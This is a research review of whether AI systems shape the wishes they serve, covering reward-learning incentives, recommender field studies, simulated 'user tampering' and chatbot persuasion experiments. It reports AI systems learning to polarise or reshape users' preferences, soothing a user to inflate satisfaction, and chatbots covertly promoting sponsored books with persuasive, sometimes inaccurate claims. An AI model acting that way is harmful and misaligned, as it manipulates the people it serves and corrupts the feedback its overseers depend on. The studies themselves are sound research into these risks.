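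Recording people's wishes is another weak point because, as *Constructive Alignment* stresses, asking people what they want helps to form what they want. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the probabilities are identical. Whoever asks the questions therefore has some influence over the record. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) explains that an AI would gain from using that influence if it were learning a reward function and maximising it at the same time, because the human's feedback would become something for it to optimise. Designers can prevent this by completing the record before the AI starts to act and by keeping the AI out of the interview.

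An AI that serves a person's starting wishes can lock those wishes in, but it can also lead the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it. The best plan by his starting wishes is still to make him a poet and then keep urging him to remain one. Once he is a poet, he rates each step of that life at −10, which adds up to −1,000 over a hundred steps. The AI's score doesn't include these later ratings, so the plan would stay the same however low they were.

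The assistant can be defended up to a point. Derek put the ambition above his own happiness from the beginning, and a friend who helped him try would have done nothing wrong. But a good friend would stop pushing once Derek had tried the life and hated it. Judging the assistant by Derek's earlier wishes removes its direct reason to change him, but giving him what he first wanted still changes him as a side effect.

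Derek at least knows that something is wrong and can say so. Lock-in may be much harder to notice, because people don't miss a wish they never formed.

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for each target in five small examples, and the moment-by-moment and starting-wishes targets fail in mostly different examples. With the moment-by-moment target, the AI converts Bob and nudges tired Diana to exercise, but it leaves Derek and the water drinker alone. With the starting-wishes target, it leaves natural Bob and tired Diana alone, but it makes Derek a poet and frightens the water drinker. It also keeps showing clickbait to a user who responded to clickbait at the start, whereas the moment-by-moment AI shows none until the last step. These examples don't show how often each failure would happen in practice.

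### Wishes held at the end

The main attraction of judging by end wishes is that people often understand an experience better once it is over. A student who hated practising scales may be grateful for them ten years later. Judging by end wishes also works well in the clickbait example, where the best policy is to show ordinary news throughout, because a reader disillusioned by clickbait would rate the clickbait badly in retrospect.

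Carroll and colleagues nevertheless judge this target more open to influence than the moment-by-moment one, because it ignores the person's earlier ratings entirely. Under the moment-by-moment target, natural Bob rates the first push, and his −100 makes conversion a poor plan at short horizons. Under the end-wishes target, he rates nothing. If the AI pushes at every one of H steps, Bob ends as a conspiracy theorist and rates all the pushes at +100, including the first. The totals are

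100H for pushing throughout, and 10H for doing nothing throughout.

At a horizon of one, the comparison is 100 against 10, so the AI converts Bob at once. The calculation does not include natural Bob's objections, however strong they are.

The change also doesn't have to last. An assistant could neglect Alice's diet for a year and then soothe her worries about her health in the week before she gives her verdict. In Carroll and colleagues' version, the assistant learns during training that soothing her concerns leads to more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

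For Derek, the best end-wishes policy in the paper is to keep him a poet until the last step and then stop encouraging him, presumably because his old ambition returns when the encouragement ends. He is then once again glad to have been a poet when he judges his life, even though he disliked that life while he was living it.

The common safeguard of asking people afterwards whether they are content is weak here, because the AI gains by changing their answer. An outsider with a record of Alice's earlier wishes could notice the change, just as with the moment-by-moment target. Otherwise, the end-wishes target is worse. Changing an end wish should take no more effort than changing a present one, since an end wish is just a present wish at a later date. But the AI can time the change for when Alice's wishes are judged, and it loses nothing if she objects before then.

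### Considered wishes

Considered wishes seem much harder to reshape. Flattering Alice may change what she asks for tonight, but it should not change what she would want if she were calm and well informed. Carroll and colleagues cite two well-known versions of this idea. The philosopher Roderick Firth appealed to the judgement of an all-knowing ideal observer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

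Defenders of this target can say that a hypothetical standard cannot be altered. Everitt and colleagues describe a design that makes this claim precise. The agent treats the user's true reward function as a fixed unknown and whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. By definition, the agent cannot tamper with that function. Under suitable assumptions, its only reason to influence the user's answers is to make them more informative. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls such a learning process "uninfluenceable" because the reward function depends only on the environment, and learning it resembles updating beliefs on evidence. Such an agent has no reason to flatter Alice, since flattery would not change the function it is trying to learn.

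The reply is correct about the standard, but an AI only ever has an estimate of it, and somebody has to decide how Alice's words should affect that estimate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the results are highly sensitive to this choice. Since nobody observes the true reward function, the agent cannot learn from data how people's behaviour relates to it, so the designer has to specify the relation. One suggestion is to assume that users pursue what they want more or less rationally, but that assumption does not cover answers the agent has itself distorted.

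If the designer's formula gives Alice's answers the same weight whether or not she has been flattered, the agent will take the flattered answers at face value. It will then serve wishes shaped by flattery, even if it has no plan to mislead itself. The problem is worse when trial-and-error training rewards a system according to the estimate of her wishes, because the system gains whenever its behaviour moves that estimate towards something easier to satisfy.

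Even seeking more informative answers from a user can be a problem. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates the user to find out what she prefers. They also warn that the agent may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. For example, the user might say no, and the agent might conclude that she would agree if she were better informed.

Designers could try to avoid the estimate by correcting Alice's answers for every human bias, or by putting her in a state where she would have none. Carroll and colleagues doubt that either will work, because nobody has a full mathematical model of human bias and the ideal states that philosophers describe are unattainable. They also question whether each person has a single true reward function.

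A more practical approach is for the AI to help people reflect and then act on what they conclude. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes dialogues in which a language model helps users work out and refine how an AI agent should act. This makes sense because people in new contexts rarely have ready-made preferences and often form them through reflection. But whoever guides that reflection also helps to form the preferences. An AI could choose which considerations Alice hears first, which of her doubts to press and when to stop. It might lead her to conclude that on balance she worries too much about food, without telling her anything false or changing what she orders that evening.

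*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) asks how to support people's inner deliberation without manipulating them or making them too reliant on AI, and warns that they may surrender to an AI's suggestion or objection. It also cites a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, who found that a chat assistant that suggested messages during divisive political conversations improved those conversations without manipulating the participants' views. But an assistant that helps two people talk to each other has less incentive to influence their conclusions than one whose own success depends on what they conclude.

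A deeper difficulty is that there may be no fixed standard for the AI to estimate. *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. It questions whether this view can provide an authoritative standard without strong empirical assumptions, partly because the idealised version may be indeterminate. Suppose one careful course of reflection would lead Alice to keep her diet, and another, equally careful, would lead her to relax it. If nothing makes either conclusion the right one, an AI that steers her towards the easier one has not distorted her considered wishes. The defenders' reply therefore works only if there is a fixed answer that the AI could get wrong.

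Influence over reflection is also hard to detect. Alice's requests may stay the same, so comparing old requests with new ones wouldn't reveal it. She may notice that the assistant sometimes overrides her, but an assistant with an accurate estimate of her considered wishes would sometimes do so too. To tell the two assistants apart, somebody would have to examine how the assistant arrived at its estimate.

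### When present wishes really are the easiest

Present wishes are easier to reshape than starting wishes, because nobody can change what a person wanted in the past. This protects starting wishes only if someone finishes recording them before the AI can affect the record. But an AI that follows the record faithfully may resist changes that the person would welcome or, as with Derek, keep serving an ambition he has lost.

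Whether present wishes are easier to reshape than considered ones depends on what "considered wishes" means. If it means a hypothetical standard, and that standard is determinate, then present wishes are easier to change, because the AI cannot change the standard. If it means the estimate an AI uses, present wishes may be harder to change, because the estimate can shift without any change in the person, and a crude estimate could be very easy to shift.

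Present wishes are not the easiest to reshape, because the wishes a person has at the end take no more effort to change. An AI that serves those end wishes can benefit from changing them even if it plans only one step ahead, whereas an AI that serves present wishes needs at least one more step to satisfy the new wish. Influence on present wishes isn't the hardest to notice either, because it at least leaves a trail of changed requests, which locking in a person's wishes or steering their reflection may not.

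The objection does not require present wishes to be the easiest to reshape. An AI scored on satisfying people's wishes moment by moment can influence those wishes for as long as it acts, and people keep revealing them. An AI that works from a single early record of someone's wishes never learns whether changing that person would have raised its score, and one that waits for a final verdict learns this only once per person. A system that registers every click learns this within seconds and can try something else.

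## Have recommender systems changed what people want?

Recommender systems have been recording clicks and adjusting to them for years, and YouTube alone has more than 2.6 billion users. If systems that serve present wishes tend to reshape them, the effect should have shown up among users of recommender systems by now. Critics often say it has, but "the algorithm changed people" can mean four different things, and people often offer evidence for one as proof of another.

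Suppose a man joins a video service to watch cookery and six months later watches mostly chess. The service may have changed:

1. what he sees, by filling his home page with chess
2. what he does, if he watches more chess than he otherwise would have
3. what he wants, if he would now go looking for chess on a service with no recommendations at all
4. what he wants, in the direction of what is easier to satisfy, because training had strengthened whatever keeps people watching and chess fans keep watching longer

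Only the last of these is the objection to serving present wishes. Proving it takes evidence that his wishes changed and evidence about why the service behaves as it does.

### What people see

Recommender systems clearly change what people see, but the size and direction of the change are less obvious. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, measured both on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Users could choose a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, or an algorithmic feed, which added posts from other accounts and changed the order. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed also had 27% more posts from political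 activists, 58% fewer from news organisations, 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts.

The pattern was different on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers moved consenting users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones. On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more untrustworthy content, so the algorithms had apparently been limiting some of the material that critics accuse such algorithms of spreading. On Facebook, however, the chronological feed also showed people less incivility.

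Other researchers use bots, automated accounts that follow a script to watch videos. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, the bots' feeds leaned Republican, and the researchers modeled what the bots would have received if only likes, views and similar measures had driven the recommendations. A bot has no tastes to change, so such an audit can only measure what a service shows.

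### What people do

Feeds affect behaviour too. Facebook and Instagram users who moved to chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. On X, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Among those who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, 82% of the people moved to the algorithmic feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who moved were also more likely to follow a conservative account by the end (11.7% against 8.0%).

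Without random assignment, it is hard to tell whether recommendations changed a person's tastes (influence) or the person's existing tastes determined what they watched, and therefore what the service recommended (selection). In both cases, someone who watches a lot of extreme videos also receives a lot of extreme recommendations. Similarly, a man who starts watching chess videos might be doing so because he joined a chess club, not because the service recommended them.

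Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the effect of recommendations from that of users' own preferences. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of nearly 88,000 Americans, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one always took the top suggestion beside the video, one picked at random from the other suggestions there, and one picked at random from the home page.

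On average, the bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real person did, the opposite of what should have happened if the recommendations had been pulling viewers towards the extremes. The difference was small for centrist viewers and larger for more partisan ones.

The same method helps to explain why, in earlier research, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession tended to watch more partisan videos afterwards. Bots with the same burst of viewing in their history went on to see videos that were less partisan than those the people watched, which is evidence against the recommender overreacting to the burst. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that a burst is a sign that the viewer's own interests are changing.

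In another experiment, bots first copied a far-right viewer and then switched to a centrist's videos. After 30 to 40 of those, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from beside the video, though a few remained on the home page. YouTube's recommender seems to have adjusted to what the bots now watched. This doesn't fit the case of Bob and the conspiracy videos, where the best plan was to keep promoting those videos so that Bob would stay converted.

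This design cannot show where a user's taste came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure a user's preference as the partisanship of what the real person watched minus the partisanship of what the bot watched. But the real person chose those videos after using YouTube, in many cases probably for years. If recommendations had turned him into a far-right viewer in 2018, the method would count his far-right taste as his own. The method can still show that the recommender was not making him more partisan during the period studied. The researchers limit their findings to the period after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut the time people spent on borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%.

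Their main measure is also political, so a recommender that gradually turned partisans into fans of light entertainment would appear to have a moderating effect, even if it changed them because such fans are easier to keep watching.

A proven change in behaviour may not be a change in wishes either. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user whose deliberate side decides whether to start something and whose impulsive side decides how long it goes on. For example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she listens for 60 minutes whenever she accepts the singer and for 30 minutes whenever she accepts calm music. A service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer unless the listener refuses more than half the time, which brings the average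 below 30 minutes. If she refuses less often, she will spend her working day listening to the singer, although she wanted calm music all along. This is a theoretical model, and Shirali has no field data on how common such listeners are. Platforms mostly rely on records of behaviour, and Franklin and colleagues report that recommenders have largely stopped using people's own ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well.

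### What people want

The experiment on X comes closer to measuring wishes because participants ranked policy areas by priority. A view on what the government should deal with first is a kind of wish, while a view on whether an investigation is lawful is mostly a belief.

About 1,200 of the participants had started on the chronological feed. Those who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On a combined measure of priorities, the shift was 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.20). They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president.

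The feed had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other one (affective polarisation). *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than several weeks to change.

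There is randomised evidence that a real feed algorithm slightly changed something close to what people want, but the survey can't distinguish a change in wishes from a change in beliefs. Someone who sees more posts about crime may give it a higher priority because they now believe it is rising, while caring about safety exactly as much as before.

The algorithmic feed is the default on X, and 76% of participants had started on it. When Gauthier and colleagues moved some of these people to the chronological feed, their political attitudes did not move back. Their agreement with Republican priorities was 0.9 points higher than that of the people who stayed on the algorithmic feed (P = 0.40), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.2 to +3.1 points. If leaving the algorithm had simply reversed the effect of joining it, the difference would have been about −4.7 points, well outside that interval.

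Gauthier and colleagues infer that first exposure to the algorithm has persistent effects, which they explain by changes in whom people follow. People on the algorithmic feed begin to follow conservative activists and keep following them after leaving that feed. Some people who had started on the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic one for seven weeks. Their chronological feeds had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who didn't switch.

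On this account, though, the lasting effect may come from a continued supply of posts rather than a changed wish. A user who has followed an activist keeps seeing his posts every day. To test whether her new priorities would last without them, researchers would have to clear the list of accounts she follows, wait, and survey her again. Gauthier and colleagues did not move anyone onto the algorithm, then take them off it and survey them later. They also mention a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised, which suggests that some political attitudes fade without continued exposure.

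The asymmetry could also reflect existing differences between the two groups, because nobody randomly assigned people to the feed they were using before the experiment. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may have wanted more control or reacted differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on age, education and other background characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that personality differences could still contribute.

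If the persistence is real, it affects how to interpret the Facebook and Instagram experiment that took people off algorithmic feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* reports the same null result for two related experiments, one that reduced content from like-minded sources and one that reduced reshared posts. All three removed or reduced something people had already lived with, often for years. If a feed has most of its effect early on, taking it away for a few months will reveal little about that effect.

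What a feed promotes may matter as much as whether an algorithm arranges it. During the 2024 US election campaign, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds on X. This changed how those people felt about their political opponents (affective polarisation). An expert cautioned in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain that the study measured only short-term effects, in the most heated phase of the election, on users whose feeds were already full of politics. Because the researchers chose the ranking, the experiment also doesn't show what a platform's own ranking does.

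The evidence outside politics is thinner, although the objection is about wishes of every kind. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) reviews several studies of taste. In one, from 2013, Adomavicius and colleagues examined how the ratings displayed on a shopping site affect people's preferences when they consume the item. They called the result an anchoring effect, meaning that people's judgements stay close to a number they have just seen. This is reasonably direct evidence that a recommender can affect how much people say they like things. But a person who has seen a four-star rating may give a film four stars without enjoying it any more, and an effect at the time of consumption may not last.

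Porcaro and colleagues (2024) studied how music recommendations affected listening patterns over time, which is evidence about behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that a film recommender gave users a narrower range of suggestions over time, and that users who took the suggestions had a positive experience. The film results would look the same whether the system had narrowed people's tastes and then satisfied them or had gradually learned what they liked.

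### What short experiments can rule out

The most direct test of whether slanted recommendations change people's minds found almost no effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that imitated YouTube. Some participants received two suggestions from each political side, while others received three from one side and one from the other. The more partisan suggestions had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes before answering the survey, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. An earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), warns that there are practical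 limits to the size of effect that academic experiments can detect.

Those limits matter most for slow change, which an experiment could easily miss. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed shifts a wish by 0.01 standard deviations a week. After seven weeks, the shift is 0.07 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5% threshold. The two groups of X users who had started with the chronological feed had about 600 people each. Yet if the weekly shifts kept adding up for five years, they would total 2.6 standard deviations, a very large change in what a person wants.

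There is no particular reason to expect the shifts to keep adding up. People get bored, friends and events pull them in other directions, and a feed that has moved someone's priorities a little may be unable to move them further. Using slow accumulation to explain every null result also makes the claim nearly impossible to test.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If recommendations moved one viewer in a hundred by a full standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. Heavy consumption of far-right videos is about that rare, appearing in just over 1% of the viewing histories that Hosseinmardi and colleagues sampled.

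The null results still count heavily against strong claims. If feeds shifted people by 0.1 standard deviations a week, the change after seven weeks would be 0.7 standard deviations, and about 32 people in each group would be enough to detect it. Experiments with thousands of people found neither that half an hour of one-sided suggestions radicalises the average viewer nor that ordinary users return to moderate views within weeks if a platform turns its algorithm off. The experiments don't rule out influence that is small, slow, confined to a minority or mostly complete before the studies began.

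### Whether optimisation moved anyone's wishes

None of these field studies shows that optimising a recommender to satisfy people's wishes led it to make those wishes easier to satisfy. In the experiment on X, users' priorities shifted and engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations, but the shift need not have caused the rise, because a more interesting feed would raise engagement even if nobody's priorities changed. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether the people whose views had shifted were easier to satisfy afterwards. They also note that what a platform promotes depends partly on its owner's preferences.

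The evidence on whether recommender systems change what people want comes from simulations, in which researchers write the rules for how users change. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise engagement over time. They define user tampering as what happens when a recommender changes a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement.

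Their argument begins with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the pictures. The recommender has identical records for both, but only the first student is likely to click on an article about national politics. So what a user clicks next depends on interests that the record doesn't show, and today's recommendation can change those interests.

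In their simulation, a recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. It consistently learned to make early suggestions that polarised the simulated users, because later suggestions matching the polarised views then succeeded more often.

The result depends on how the simulated users respond. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, explains that they become more polarised after they see opposing views, an effect that Bail and colleagues reported in a 2018 study of social media. The recommender can therefore push a simulated left-wing user further left by showing him right-wing posts. The later experiment on X gives this assumption little support. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, but their views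 hardly changed. The shift towards conservative positions came from Republicans and independents. The experiment doesn't refute the assumption, because the sample was too small to compare parties reliably and the increase in conservative posts was modest. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so even within the simulation it is unclear whether the recommender changed what users want or what they think is true.

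Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, published a more detailed simulation two years before the model with Bob in it. They represented each user's taste as a direction, measured in degrees round a circle. At each step the user sees a selection of items and picks one with probability proportional to

(how common the item is in the selection) × e^(β × value),

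where the value is how well the item matches the user's current taste and β is how reliably the user picks the better match. For a choice between two equally common items with values 1 and 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

The researchers made β depend on the taste. β peaked at 1 for tastes around 80 degrees and at 4 for tastes around 270 degrees, so some tastes were much easier to serve than others. Every user started near 130 degrees. Users also helped to change their own tastes. In line with a theory from economics, they drifted towards tastes they expected the service to satisfy better, while giving some weight to the ones they already had.

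A recommender that maximised long-term engagement moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. As a no-AI baseline, the researchers used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. With these, tastes stayed fairly spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

Scoring the same choices by different tastes brings out what had happened. These are average totals per simulated user:

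| Recommender | By the user's tastes at the time | By the user's starting tastes | By the tastes random recommendations would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on the moment-by-moment target, which judges recommendations by the tastes users have at the time, so an engineer who looked only at engagement would have chosen it. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the tastes users started with.

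The last row is for a recommender penalised for shifting people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues trained it on the sum of all three scores in the table, so it gained less from a suggestion that suited only the altered user. Its tastes-at-the-time score fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of engagement slight, but few companies would agree. This recommender has the highest sum of the three scores, which is unsurprising because they trained it to maximise that sum.

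On a real service, nobody can observe users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a designer could estimate them. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated browsing histories and used it to predict how tastes would shift. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how much worse the harmful one was. When they trained a long-term recommender against this model without the penalty, the model estimated its combined score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36.

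This simulation contains every step of the objection, but the researchers built in most of them. They decided that users' tastes would respond to recommendations and that some tastes would be easier to serve, and they acknowledge choosing a set-up in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift people. The recommender found the strategy by trial and error, which shows that ordinary training can discover it in such a set-up. Real people may not change in the way the simulated ones do, and Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that it would work the same way with real users.

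A drift towards easy tastes on a real platform would not be enough to prove the point either. Lankireddy and colleagues analyse a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed and is not designed to change them, although those tastes move towards whatever it recommends. It can polarise its users by accident if it mostly repeats suggestions that have worked before. Kasirzadeh and Evans also discuss work by Krueger and colleagues on another possibility, that a system attracts more users who are easier to serve, which changes the average user without changing any individual.

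*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) combined a mathematical model with interactive experiments in which hundreds of participants used rankings that changed in response to what they did. This comes closer to testing the effect of a ranking's goal, since the title's claim is about rewarding engagement. But such a ranking can amplify extreme material by promoting what the most extreme participants click on, so amplification alone would not show that anyone's wishes had changed.

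A decisive test would randomly assign people to two recommenders that draw on the same videos and differ only in whether they are trained to count later engagement. For a year or more, researchers would measure what people want without using the platform's own records. They would then give everyone the same feed and check whether the people whose recommender counted later engagement had become easier to satisfy. Major platforms, including Facebook, have begun to use recommenders that learn to maximise long-term engagement, so the systems to test already exist. Outside researchers can reorder a feed with a browser extension, but only the platform can retrain its recommender with a different goal.

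## How far can a chatbot move what a person wants, and for how long?

Outside researchers have more control when they run their own chatbot. They write its instructions, choose at random who talks to it, and question people before and after. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before they collected the data.

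### AI against expert persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Some talked to an AI model and others to a human, without knowing which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject instead. The persuading models had instructions to win people over by giving them information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

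The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues also hired professional fundraisers and held a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive. The table gives the shift in participants' agreement compared with the control group.

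| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

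Of the original 56 debaters, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching with a training tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about 1 point could have been chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6) when the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' speed and length. The models normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54.

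Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI persuades people more than humans do because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved people. This is a correlation between group averages, and the researchers cannot tell why it holds. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

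The claims did not have to be true to persuade, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (75% of the variation) than the total number did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. If manipulation can work by exploiting a person's judgement, her impression that a conversation was honest is weak evidence that it was.

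The fourth experiment involved real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a fundraiser. The fundraisers came from a firm that had collected for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### What is left months later

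In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the proposals they had discussed 5 to 10 months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers gave people a new £1 about four and a half months later and detected no effect of either the AI or the fundraisers.

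The follow-up was not part of the preregistered plan, and the true effect could be close to zero rather than 1.9 points. If the effect is real, participants in the original experiments were not simply telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because an effect of politeness would be unlikely to last ten months.

In an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If an effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, about one ten-thousandth of it would be left after ten months, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% in the later study. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and different people, but it suggests that most of the change disappears within weeks and a small remainder fades much more slowly.

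One small experiment on moral judgement found that a chatbot's influence had not faded after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot with hidden instructions then argued for leniency if the rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the conversation and were at 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8.

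These judgements are closer to values than policy opinions are, so the result would be important if it held up. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer twice. Ratings of the control scenarios did not change, but their average was already near the middle, so drift from the two ends could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. An experiment would be more convincing if the chatbot argued away from the middle, or if many more people took part.

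### Steering the choice of a book

An assistant that serves present wishes will more often help people choose products than debate policy with them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how far an assistant can steer such a choice. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers browsed a catalogue of 5,495 titles and picked one to receive. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

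Some participants used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. In one version, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to promote the sponsored books. The first of these added no further conditions, the second included a warning to the participant and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, and the third told the chatbot to hide what it was doing.

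| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
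| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

When a chat put sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, which is not reliably different from the 22.4% who did so on the search page. Instructing the chatbot to promote the sponsored books more than doubled the share of people who chose one. The models praised these books, but praise did not predict whether people chose them. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached caveats to the other books or described those books flatly. The study did not control when the models used these tactics, so the link may not be causal.

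The warning and labels cut the share from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label without treating the chatbot's arguments as advertising. Warnings may work better in other settings, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before a political conversation helped.

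After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of genuine conviction, because people whom a chatbot had merely pushed into a choice should have been quick to drop it. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let everyone decide again. Most of those who had kept the book still did, but in the three groups that had faced active promotion, the share keeping it fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it at first.

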